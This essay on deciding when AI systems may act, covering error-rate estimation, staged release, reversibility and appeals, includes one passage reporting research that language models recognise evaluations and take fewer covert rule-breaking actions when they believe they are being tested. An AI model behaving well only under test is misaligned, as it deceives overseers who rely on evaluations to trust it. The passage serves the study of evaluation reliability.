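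The best-known version of this argument is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on driverless cars. It starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a similar death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough for the equivalent comparison.

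The 400-year figure depends on the size of the fleet. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, Jones (2025) quoted Strigini, who defended the RAND conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is miles without an accident. A participant in the thread asked why there should be only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. At that rate, they would pass 275 million in just over five months. The point about the arithmetic is fair, but those cars would be on public roads before anyone had shown that they were reliable enough. Robotaxi companies have taken this route on a smaller scale, and their crash records belong with the discussion of driving automation.

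Ashmore (2014) was less pessimistic about software, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. They added that someone has to work out whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than producing it. This checking is the main obstacle at the benefits agency, where the software might get through 30,000 old files overnight. If a caseworker needs two hours to establish the truth about each file, checking them all would take 60,000 hours.

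### What breaks the calculation

A system's clean record is good evidence of its reliability only under similar conditions. Nolla's pilot is for adults, but Fadul told KSL that he would eventually like to include patients from the age of 13. Five hundred successful adult cases would be weak evidence about 13-year-olds, just as HMRC's pilot was weak evidence about the scheme that followed it.

Updates cause a similar problem, because replacing the model inside a system makes it a different system from the one that was tested. Strictly speaking, the count of error-free cases goes back to zero. Starting again would be excessive after a small correction, but developers can't assume that a newer model is at least as good at every task. A quicker check is to run both versions on the same stored cases and look at where they differ. If they differ on 40 of 10,000 cases, for example, experts can concentrate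 on those 40. This works less well if the developers have used the same cases to tune the new version, and it doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

The rule of three also assumes that errors are independent, but software tends to fail repeatedly on the same kind of case. Suppose the 500 acne patients include only five with a particular skin condition. Even if all five did well, the upper bound on the error rate for that group would be 45%, not 0.6%. For the same reason, if a supplier makes 30,000 test files by changing the names and dates in 300 originals, they may provide little more evidence than the originals alone.

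Some errors go unnoticed. If reviewers catch only half of the mistakes, 500 apparently clean cases rule out only error rates above 1.2%, twice the limit that would apply if reviewers caught every mistake. The agency would find missed fraud especially hard to detect, because people who get away with fraud don't report it. Using a second AI model as the checker would save time, but Kim and colleagues found that models often make the same mistakes, which suggests that the checker would miss some of the errors that matter most.

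A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution for its duration, so more laboratory tests would only have produced more misleading results. Language models can do something similar without being programmed to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that altered models' written reasoning. The models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when that reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more when it did not.

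This problem is worse than the others because a larger test does not help. A model that behaves well only in situations that look like tests could pass a million test cases and still misbehave often in use. Testers can make their cases more realistic, or check a random sample of real decisions after release. The problem may be a remote concern for an acne app, but it is a serious one for AI agents with access to a company's computers or money.

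### Releasing a system in stages

Since some evidence comes only from real use, a common solution is to release a system to a few people under close supervision and expand as the record grows. Kalra and Paddock recommended rules for driverless cars that could change with the technology. Medicine already takes a gradual approach with doctors, who train for years before they get a licence. Sunil reported that Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, and other experts want AI prescribers to meet comparable standards. A new doctor doesn't need a record of 30,000 clean cases, but a fault in an app can reach every user rather than just one doctor's patients, so its makers should have to show more evidence before they expand it.

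The rule of three can help decide how fast to expand. After n clean cases, the error rate could still be about 3/n, so if each stage is as large as the whole record so far, it might contain about three errors, however large the programme becomes. Utah's pilot grows faster. After 100 clean cases, a second stage of 500 patients could include as many as 15 with a serious error, and if 20,000 people signed up after 500 clean cases, as many as 120 could have one. For a mild rash, that risk is probably acceptable. For a drug that could kill someone, the stages should be much smaller, or a doctor should go on approving prescriptions for much longer.

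Critics reply that staged release makes early users the test subjects. The dispute intensified over Utah's Doctronic pilot, whose users pay $4.99 a month. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter of April 20 that it had learned of the state's agreement with the company only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). TechTarget reported that the board wanted the state to suspend the pilot because renewing a prescription involves checking for side effects and new drug interactions. State officials answered that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation and that the system could not start new treatments or handle controlled substances.

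The officials had a good answer about the first stage, but the board's concern applies more strongly to the later ones. Nolla's pilot partly addresses it. Members of the licensing board helped plan the pilot, patients give informed consent, and they can message a doctor at any time. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla* (2026) also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. This moves some of the cost of an error from the patient to the company, although an injured patient would still have to pursue a claim.

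Consent is a reasonable basis for testing an acne cream on adults who could see a dermatologist instead. It is a weaker basis for people with no doctor nearby, even though they may gain the most from the app. Pedestrians don't consent to sharing the road with a test car, and benefits recipients can't choose another agency.

The agency can get much of its evidence without putting anyone at risk. It can run the software silently for six months while caseworkers decide as usual, and then compare the software's decisions with theirs. If caseworkers properly investigate the cases that the software would have suspended, the agency can count how many of those suspensions would have been wrong. This trial can't show how many recipients would fail to answer the agency's letter, or how long a wrongly suspended household would wait for its money. To learn that, the agency has to suspend some payments,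 and it should start with few enough that a caseworker can phone every affected household within a day.

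## Reversibility: what can be undone, how fast and at what cost

If the agency phones every affected household within a day, its mistakes become cheaper, because it can restore most payments before the rent is due. Lawmakers tend to treat reversibility as a single property, as in the EU's AI Act and Canada's questionnaire for federal departments. It is more useful to split it into four questions:

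- Can anyone cancel the act itself?
- Can anyone restore the person to the position they were in before?
- How soon does someone notice the error?
- Who pays for correcting it, and for whatever nobody can correct?

The answers can differ a great deal for the same mistake.

| Error | Cancel the act? | Restore the person? | When does someone notice? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop charges a customer twice | Yes, with a refund | Nearly always | When the customer reads the bank statement | The shop |
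| An agency wrongly suspends a benefit and the landlord evicts the family | Yes, with back payment | No, if the flat has a new tenant | The family at once, the agency when it checks | The agency repays the benefit, but the family bears the eviction |
| A government deports someone who was entitled to stay | Partly, by letting the person return | Not for the time lost or any harm suffered abroad | The person at once, the government perhaps much later | Mostly the person and their relatives |
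| A clinic sends a patient's record to strangers | No, once they have read or copied it | No | Possibly never | Mostly the patient |
| Software clears a scan that shows a tumour | Yes, a doctor can correct the report | Only if treatment still works | Often when symptoms appear | Mostly the patient |

The missed diagnosis is among the easiest of these acts to cancel, since a doctor can correct the report in a minute. It is also among the worst errors, because the tumour has been growing since the scan. An organisation that looks only at its own files could mistake the decision for a reversible one. The Supreme Court came close to making this mistake in *Mathews* when it relied on back payment.

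A family whose money stops will usually complain, but a patient told by letter that the scan was clear has no reason to. Hospitals therefore have to search for missed tumours, for example by having a second doctor read a sample of the cleared scans. The clinic's patient, whose record strangers now have, may not complain either, because the strangers are unlikely to mention it.

Some decisions also take away the means of reversing them. A deported person may know immediately that the government has made a mistake, but must prove it from another country, perhaps without documents or a lawyer. Suspending a benefit can have a milder effect of this kind if the recipient can no longer afford phone credit to call the agency. Checks before such decisions take effect are much more useful than an appeal afterwards.

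An organisation tends to try harder to avoid mistakes when it pays for them. A shop that refunds every wrong charge has a good reason to fix its billing software. A clinic that leaks a patient's records may lose very little unless a regulator fines it or the patient sues, so it may spend too little on prevention.

### How faster correction lowers the threshold

Reversibility affects the deployment threshold through the cost of an error. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs 2 if the agency corrects it within a week and 30 on average if it takes longer, because some of those households lose their homes. If the agency corrects three-quarters of them within a week, the average cost is

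0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 30 = 9

which is the value the agency used earlier for C_FP, and which gave a threshold of 0.9.

If the phone calls raise the share corrected within a week to 95%, the average cost falls to 3.4 and the threshold to about 0.77. The agency can let the software act on weaker evidence because staff catch its mistakes sooner, even though the software is no more accurate. If staff cuts instead reduced the share to 50%, the average cost would be 16 and the threshold about 0.94.

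This is a good argument for spending money on correction as well as on better software. But it leaves out the cost of the calls, and a lower threshold interrupts payments to more households that are entitled to them. The agency should also measure how quickly it corrects mistakes before it relies on the lower figure, because a plan to phone people within a day will do little good if the phone numbers on file are out of date.

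### Remediability in the UN principles

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) base the severity of a harm on its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its "irremediable character" (how far it can be put right). The UN's guide to these principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines irremediability as any limit on restoring people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Money counts only to the extent that it helps restore them to that situation.

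Whether a decision can be remedied depends mainly on whether the person affected can be restored to their earlier position. Cancelling the decision matters only if it helps to do that. Back payment is a full remedy for a family that borrowed from a relative for a week, but not for one that now lives in a hostel.

The UN thus counts reversibility as part of severity, unlike Germany's Data Ethics Commission. Under the guide, a harm can count as severe on any one of the three grounds, so a wrongful deportation can be severe even if it affects only one person.

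Speed matters too. Under the principles, companies that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe ones and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. The guide gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers, who may have moved away to find other work if the company takes too long to offer their jobs back.

The guide is more controversial on probability. It says that a low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe harm less priority, and that companies should consider whether they could remedy a harm before they postpone dealing with it. This conflicts with the expected-cost formula, in which halving the probability of an error has the same effect as halving its cost. Taken to an extreme, this approach could lead a company to work on a one-in-a-billion disaster while common injuries continued. But it is a sensible correction where the low probability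 is itself doubtful, as it is for errors too rare to show up in a trial.

Under the principles, a company that causes or contributes to a harm should also provide a remedy or cooperate in one. A company connected to the harm only through a business relationship does not have to, although it should use any influence it has to prevent a recurrence. With AI systems, the buyer may blame the supplier's model while the supplier blames the way the buyer used it. A contract that specifies who pays for which errors would at least spare the injured person that dispute. A UN working group warned in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) that existing means of obtaining a remedy were struggling to keep up with the spread of AI systems.

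### What "irreversible" means

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tries to sort out the different meanings of "irreversible". In one sense, he notes, every loss is irreversible because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working will never get that afternoon back, so a rule against irreversible decisions in this sense would forbid every decision.

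More often, people call an effect irreversible when nobody can undo it, or when undoing it takes great effort. Irreversibility in this sense is a matter of degree, and it makes a serious harm worse without making a trivial one serious. For example, losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but hardly anyone takes special precautions against it. The UN's concept of remediability is closest to this sense.

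Economists call an investment irreversible when its costs are sunk, meaning that the investor cannot recover them. Money spent on advertising is entirely sunk, while money spent on office computers is partly sunk because they sell for less than they cost. Most of what the benefits agency spends on adapting software to its own files would be sunk. An organisation that makes such an investment gives up the chance to wait for better information, which is itself valuable.

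Sunstein also described losses that are irreversible because any replacement would be a different kind of thing. Money can't replace an extinct species, even though people would have paid only a finite amount to save it. Generous compensation doesn't give a wrongly deported father the two years he missed of his daughter's childhood. Sunstein (2018) added in *Irreparability as Irreversibility* that outsiders may never know whether a remedy is enough. This idea doesn't provide a number for the formula, but it is a good reason to ask the people harmed what they want. An evicted family might prefer a flat near the children's old school to a larger payment.

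### The option value of waiting

The economic sense of the word gives a way to calculate when to wait. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), as Sunstein recounts it, gives the example of authorities who must either preserve a redwood forest for visitors or let a company cut it down. They do not yet know how much either choice is worth. If they preserve the forest, they can still allow logging later, but they can't get the forest back if they allow logging and then discover that it was worth more. They should therefore allow logging only if its expected benefit is more than slightly higher than that of preservation.

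Economists use the term quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is hard to reverse and there is something to learn by waiting. Claude Henry published work on the idea in 1974.

Suppose a hospital is considering a new AI system. Deployment has a 0.6 probability of turning out well, for a gain of 10, and a 0.4 probability of turning out badly, for a loss of 12. If the hospital deploys it now and can't withdraw it, the expected value is

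0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2

This is positive, so a hospital that had to choose immediately and for good should deploy. But suppose that waiting for one period costs 1 and reveals for certain whether the system is good. The hospital would then deploy it only if it was, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

The information is worth 4.8, because it prevents a loss of 12 in four cases out of ten. Net of the cost of waiting, the hospital is 3.8 better off than if it had deployed at once.

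Now suppose that the hospital can withdraw a bad system at a total loss of 2, which includes the harm done before withdrawal. Deploying now is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2

| Choice | Result if the system is good | Result if it is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now with no way back | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Wait, then deploy only if it is good | 9 | −1 | 5.0 |
| Deploy now and withdraw if it is bad | 10 | −2 | 5.2 |

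When reversal causes little loss, deploying at once is slightly better than waiting. The gain from a good system appears in both calculations and cancels out. The hospital should therefore deploy now if the probability that the system is bad times the total loss from a bad system is less than the loss from waiting. In this example, the total loss must be below 2.5.

### When the argument for waiting fails

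Waiting is worthwhile only if the hospital learns something from it. If the hospital shelves the proposal for a year and learns nothing, it will face the same choice and have lost value through the delay, so waiting is worth only 0.2. An imperfect trial can still justify waiting. If a trial detects half of all bad systems and never rejects a good one, waiting for its result is worth 2.6, compared with 1.2 for deploying with no way to reverse the decision. In this example, waiting is worse than deploying irreversibly if the trial detects less than about a fifth of bad systems.

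An organization can learn some things about an AI system only by using it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is reasonable if the hospital is waiting for results from other hospitals, but not for the benefits agency, which can't learn how many people will ignore its letter until it sends some.

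A small deployment is often the best solution. Suppose the hospital uses the system for a tenth of its patients and learns from this whether the system is good. A bad system would then do a tenth of the harm. If delaying the full deployment still reduces the value by 1, the trial is worth about 4.5, which is a little less than waiting for free information but much more than deploying everywhere with no way to withdraw the system. If the possible harm is death, though, withdrawing the system won't help patients who have already died.

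The case for deploying now depends even more on detecting failures. The total loss of 2 applies only if the hospital always detects a bad system and withdraws it in time. If it misses one bad system in ten, and that system does the full 12 of harm, the average loss from a bad system rises to 3. Deploying now is then worth 4.8, and waiting is better again. An organisation that wants to rely on withdrawal should therefore be able to show how it will detect failures.

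Delay can also do irreversible harm, for example if doctors go on missing tumours that the system would find, so irreversibility alone does not show whether to deploy or wait. If those missed tumours raised the loss from waiting from 1 to 5, waiting would be worth only 1, and it would be better to deploy even if the decision could not be undone. Sunstein made the same point about climate policy. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, which favours acting early, but money spent on cutting emissions is also hard to recover, and replacing coal with nuclear power may create permanent risks of its own.

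A possible middle course is for the hospital to have the system read every scan after a doctor has. Patients would benefit at once from any extra tumours it found, and those whose tumours it missed would be no worse off than without it, provided that doctors kept reading as carefully as before. The main drawback would be false alarms and the time spent checking them.

A more technical objection concerns decisions about how much to commit. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) confirmed that the prospect of learning more makes people less willing to commit irreversibly when the choice is all-or-nothing. The result also held for a planner deciding how much farmland to pave over for roads, but not for every partial commitment.

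Epstein's counterexample was a person who divides a fixed sum between spending now and saving, and who will learn more about investment returns before deciding again. The prospect of learning is a reason to save more, because money already spent can't be invested using the new information. It is also a reason to spend more now, because better information means the person can expect to be better off later. In Epstein's model, people with low aversion to risk save more and people with high aversion save less. The prospect of learning can therefore lead a very cautious person to make a larger irreversible commitment by spending more now.

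Later economists have disagreed about how much this matters. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that the prospect of scientific progress justifies using less of a possibly harmful product now only under conditions they called "quite restrictive but plausible". *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* argues that the effect holds more widely than most economists recognise. The simple argument for waiting is fairly safe when a hospital is deciding whether to deploy a system at all, but a hospital deciding how many wards to include this year can't assume that the prospect of learning more next year always favours a smaller number.

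### Small steps that add up

A system that is easy to withdraw this year may be very hard to withdraw in seven years. Suppose the benefits agency has 40 experienced caseworkers, and each year the software takes over the work of five more of them, who leave for other jobs. A new caseworker needs a year of training beside an experienced one, who can train only one person at a time.

| Years since the software arrived | Experienced caseworkers left | Time needed to rebuild a team of 40 |
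|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 1 year |
| 4 | 20 | 1 year |
| 6 | 10 | 2 years |
| 7 | 5 | 3 years |
| 8 | 0 | Nobody is left to do the training |

The agency cuts the same number of people each year, and the early cuts are easy to reverse. By the eighth year, it can no longer work without the software, although no director decided to make the software permanent. It has also lost the people most likely to notice when the software is wrong.

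Dependence on a supplier can grow in the same way. Every new form and report that relies on the supplier's software makes switching more expensive, and rival suppliers may stop bidding for the work. The UN's *Guiding Principles* call a business relationship "crucial" if it provides something essential that has no reasonable alternative source. They describe such relationships as harder to end, but also state that the more severe the abuse, the sooner a company needs to see change. An agency in this position might discover that its software is suspending the wrong people and have to keep using it while looking for a replacement.

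Harm to the people affected can build up too. If a lender, a landlord and an employer all rely on the same mistaken record, each decision may be easy to reverse on its own, but together they could leave someone without credit, a home or a job. The Alan Turing Institute's *Anticipate impacts*, a guide for AI project teams, warns that cumulative effects are harder to identify because they are often gradual and involve several organisations. Its example is software that nudges people's behaviour. One such project may do little damage, but many could add up to mass manipulation. Reviewing each project separately would probably miss this.

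The skills worth protecting are those an organisation needs to notice errors, correct them or carry on if the software fails. Organisations often lose other skills, such as keeping card indexes, and usually nobody suffers. The agency could have caseworkers decide a random share of cases without the software, which would keep them in practice and help to measure the software's reliability. It could also require the supplier to provide all its files in a format that other companies can use.

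These precautions cost money every year and may never be needed. The agency can rebuild its team in two years if it keeps ten experienced caseworkers, or in one year if it keeps twenty. The director has to judge whether getting the team back a year sooner is worth ten more salaries.

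## Contestability: whether an affected person can get an error corrected

Caseworkers can correct a wrongful suspension only if they know about it. The benefits agency planned to find these errors by phoning every affected household. If it drops the calls to save money, recipients will have to contact the agency themselves.

Contestability, unlike reversibility, requires that the affected person be able to start the correction. An employer can put a wrongly rejected applicant back on the shortlist in seconds, until the job is filled. But an applicant whom software ranked 400th will probably receive a standard rejection or no reply, and has no reason to suspect a mistake.

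An explanation helps people contest a decision but isn't enough. An agency can explain clearly why it stopped a payment and still refuse to review the decision. And a recipient who sends in the right payslip may get the payment restored without learning how the software works.

Human oversight also differs from contestability. A caseworker who checks the software's suspensions works for the agency, chooses cases by its criteria and sees only the file, which leaves out things the recipient knows, such as that the partner with the job moved out again in March.

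### The chain from notice to remedy

A recipient has to complete several steps before an appeal can help. The shares below are invented, and each is a share of the people who completed the previous step.

| Step | How it can fail at the agency | Share who get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the decision | The letter goes to an old address | 90% |
| Reasons clear enough to answer | The letter mentions only a "data mismatch" | 70% |
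| Time and money to appeal | The recipient needs papers from a former employer within two weeks | 40% |
| An independent reviewer who gets it right | The reviewer consults the same faulty records | 80% |
| A remedy that arrives in time | Payments resume after the eviction | 90% |

Although most of these figures are respectable, their product is 18%, so more than four in five wrongly suspended households get no effective correction. Perfecting the agency's postal addresses would raise the product only to 20%. If the agency helped people obtain documents and doubled the third figure to 80%, the product would double to 36%.

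Assigning a different reviewer does not by itself make a review independent. A reviewer who relies on the same records, or on another AI model with similar blind spots, will tend to repeat the mistake. Courts are not always a safeguard either. During the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, judges upheld the tax authority's harsh demands for years.

### What appeals do to the threshold

The share of wrongful suspensions that appeals correct, q, can go straight into the cost formula. Take 9 as the average cost of a wrongful suspension without an appeal, and suppose that a successful appeal restores 80% of the harm. An error that an appeal corrects then costs 1.8, and the average is

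q × 1.8 + (1 − q) × 9 = 9(1 − 0.8q)

The cost of a missed fraud is still 1, so the threshold for suspending a payment becomes

9(1 − 0.8q) / (9(1 − 0.8q) + 1)

| Share of errors corrected on appeal (q) | Average cost of a wrongful suspension | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.64 |

An appeals process that corrected every error would let the software act on much weaker evidence, but one that corrects only a tenth of them makes almost no difference. An organisation that cites the right to appeal to justify a lower threshold therefore has to show how many wronged people appeal and win.

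The calculation still leaves out the burden of appealing. A recipient may spend two days on the phone, pay for copies and bus fares, and sleep badly for a month. If that burden adds 0.5 and every wronged household appeals successfully, the average cost is 2.3 and the threshold about 0.70. People who appeal and lose have the same trouble for nothing. The agency also has to pay staff to hear appeals, including those from people who did commit fraud, some of whom will win.

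A more serious omission is that some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that half of the wrongly suspended households lose 2 each, because they have savings or relatives, and the other half lose 16. The average is still 9. If only the better-off half manage to appeal, q is 0.5, but the average loss falls to 8.2, not 5.4. This pattern is quite likely, because illness, debt and difficulty reading make a suspension more harmful and an appeal harder.

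Lowering the threshold can also reduce q. The agency would suspend more people, more of them would appeal, and each would wait longer for an answer. So the director shouldn't use q from a year with few appeals to justify many more suspensions.

### How often patients appeal against health insurers

American health insurers provide some of the best evidence on appeals. They often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient, which is called prior authorization. The insurers' published figures cover refusals by both people and software, so they are evidence about appeals in general rather than about AI.

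The fullest figures are for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own Medicare insurance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of those. Out of every 1,000 denials, then, about 885 went unappealed, and insurers overturned about 93 of the rest and upheld 22.

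People choose whether to appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases. Even if appeals always reach the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong could therefore be very different from four in five.

| Per 1,000 denials | If few are wrong | If most are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 100 | 900 |
| Overturned on appeal | 93 | 93 |
| Upheld on appeal | 22 | 22 |
| Wrong denials that nobody appealed | 7 | 807 |
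| Share of errors corrected (q) | 93% | 10% |

If few denials are wrong, patients are very good at spotting the wrong ones and the appeals process works well, but if most are wrong, the process barely works. With the benefits agency's costs, the threshold would be about 0.70 in the first case and 0.89 in the second.

An overturned denial may not have been an error. KFF noted that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor later supplied. In that case the insurer was right to refuse given what it knew, but the patient still had to wait. A Medicare Advantage plan may also reverse its own denial because upholding it would automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. According to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the US health department's inspector general has suggested that this may help explain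 why such plans reverse themselves more often than insurers in programmes without automatic review.

That later analysis has the newest figures, for 2025. Large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage. The figure was 47% in Medicaid managed care, where private companies insure people on low incomes for the government, and 43% for plans sold on the federal marketplace set up by the Affordable Care Act. The new figures cover only the largest companies and non-urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% in Medicare Advantage doesn't show that insurers became more accurate or less willing to back down. The figures also omit the number of appeals, which insurers don't have to publish, so an insurer that reports overturning 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

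Examining a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed them, is a better way to find the error rate. The inspector general reviewed a sample from one week of Medicare Advantage denials in June 2019 and reported in 2022 that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF found that patients appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and won more than 80% of those appeals, so appeals reversed between 6% and 7.5% of all denials. Even if every reversal corrected a real error, appeals would have corrected only about half of the errors. This upper limit is rough because the two sources count different things, but it is far more informative than the overturn rate.

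Appeals are much rarer when the dispute is over a bill for treatment a patient has already had. In 2024, insurers on the federal marketplace denied about 85 million claims from in-network doctors and hospitals. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) puts the number of appeals at about 263,000, or 0.3% of those denials. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials that people appealed. If that rate holds generally, appeals reversed about one denial in a thousand.

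Many of the other denials were probably not worth appealing. A quarter of the recorded reasons were administrative, such as a duplicate claim, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. But some people don't know they can appeal beyond their insurer. In a 2023 survey, KFF found that 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. At least 5,881 marketplace appeals went to an outside reviewer in 2024, about 4% of the appeals that insurers had rejected.

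### The lawsuits over nH Predict

Patients have sued two of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealth and Humana, over a program called nH Predict. The program estimates how much care a patient will need after a serious illness or injury by comparing them with similar past patients. The plaintiffs allege that the insurers used these estimates to override doctors.

The lead plaintiff against UnitedHealth is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had fractured his leg and ankle. Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the insurer covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, after which his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter also traced the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients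 appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

The court's findings so far are narrower. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota considered the rule that Medicare patients must normally finish a four-level appeal process before they sue. None of the plaintiffs had done so. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won and paid the few claims that neared the last level, so no case could reach the final decision required to sue. The judge had to take these allegations as true at that stage and concluded that further appeals would be futile.

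The judge also found that the alleged harm was irreparable. Patients who could not afford care went without it, and some got worse or died, which no later payment could undo. He dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but kept two based on its contracts, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

No court has yet established whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage or how often it was wrong. UnitedHealth disputes that the program makes coverage decisions, and the Minnesota court's *Order* (2026) left the question for later. The order cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using nH Predict and the services of naviHealth, the company behind the program. The increase could reflect more errors, or a stricter policy that UnitedHealth would have adopted anyway.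 The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the program's design and purpose, but not its data, rules or source code. According to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), expert reports and class certification motions were still to come in August 2026, nearly three years after the case began.

The plaintiffs in the Humana case allege a problem at an earlier step. They say employees refuse to give patients the nH Predict reports on them, so patients can't find out the real basis for a denial or challenge the process behind it. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion & Order*, allowed part of the case to continue. It reasoned that someone who paid for an individual assessment and got a computer's estimate could claim breach of contract whatever the final decision on benefits, and so did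 not have to finish the appeals first. This distinction is useful because it lets people challenge a faulty process as well as its result. But the plaintiffs have had to go to federal court to do it, which few patients recovering from a broken leg could manage alone.

### Article 22 and the European rulings

EU law gives people a general right to contest some automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Organisations may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the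 decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law, because people who depend on a benefit can hardly consent freely.

The word "solely" left a gap, because one company could produce a score, a second could act on it, and each could say it had not made an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued along these lines after a lender refused someone a loan because of a SCHUFA score. The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed, holding in *SCHUFA* (2023) that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, the applicant might get no useful answer from either company, because the lender usually doesn't know how the agency arrived at the score.

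The ruling extends protection to many decisions that a person approves in name only. If the benefits agency's caseworkers nearly always accept the software's recommendation, the recommendation may count as the decision. It is less clear whether it would still count if they rejected one in five. If it doesn't, the affected person can lose the right to contest under Article 22 even though the software influenced the result.

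*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complicated formula was not enough. It might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a company could say that it would have approved the contract if the customer had lived at the same address for two years. That is much easier to contest than an equation, because the customer can check the address and produce a lease.

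Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the secret against the customer's right to know. The compromise is sensible but slow, and a customer who only wants a phone will probably try another company.

### The UK's replacement rules

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make significant automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, and no longer have to fit one of the three exceptions. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

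In return, an organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions concerning them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so the rules should still cover suspensions that a caseworker approves without reading the files. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

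The change allows more automated decisions in the UK and relies more on people to contest the wrong ones. The EU's approach prohibits some of these decisions, which protects people who wouldn't have appealed. The UK government argued that the old restriction discouraged useful automation, and a faster decision is often better for everyone if it is right. But the calculation for the benefits agency suggests that correcting errors afterwards is a good substitute only if q is high, and the Act doesn't require organisations to measure q.

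Both sets of rules provide for notice and reasons, but neither gives people money or help to prepare a challenge. The human who intervenes can work for the organisation that made the decision. Neither Article 22 nor its UK replacement automatically puts a decision on hold while someone contests it, so a household could lose its flat before winning its case.

### The case for a right to contest, and systematic faults

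The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions. American proposals at the time concentrated on checking whole systems, often before their release. Kaminski and Urban wanted to supplement those checks with a right modelled on the due process that courts require of government. One reason for such a right is that the person affected often has the facts that would expose a mistake. Another is dignity, since people have an interest in answering a decision that changes their lives, even if it is correct.

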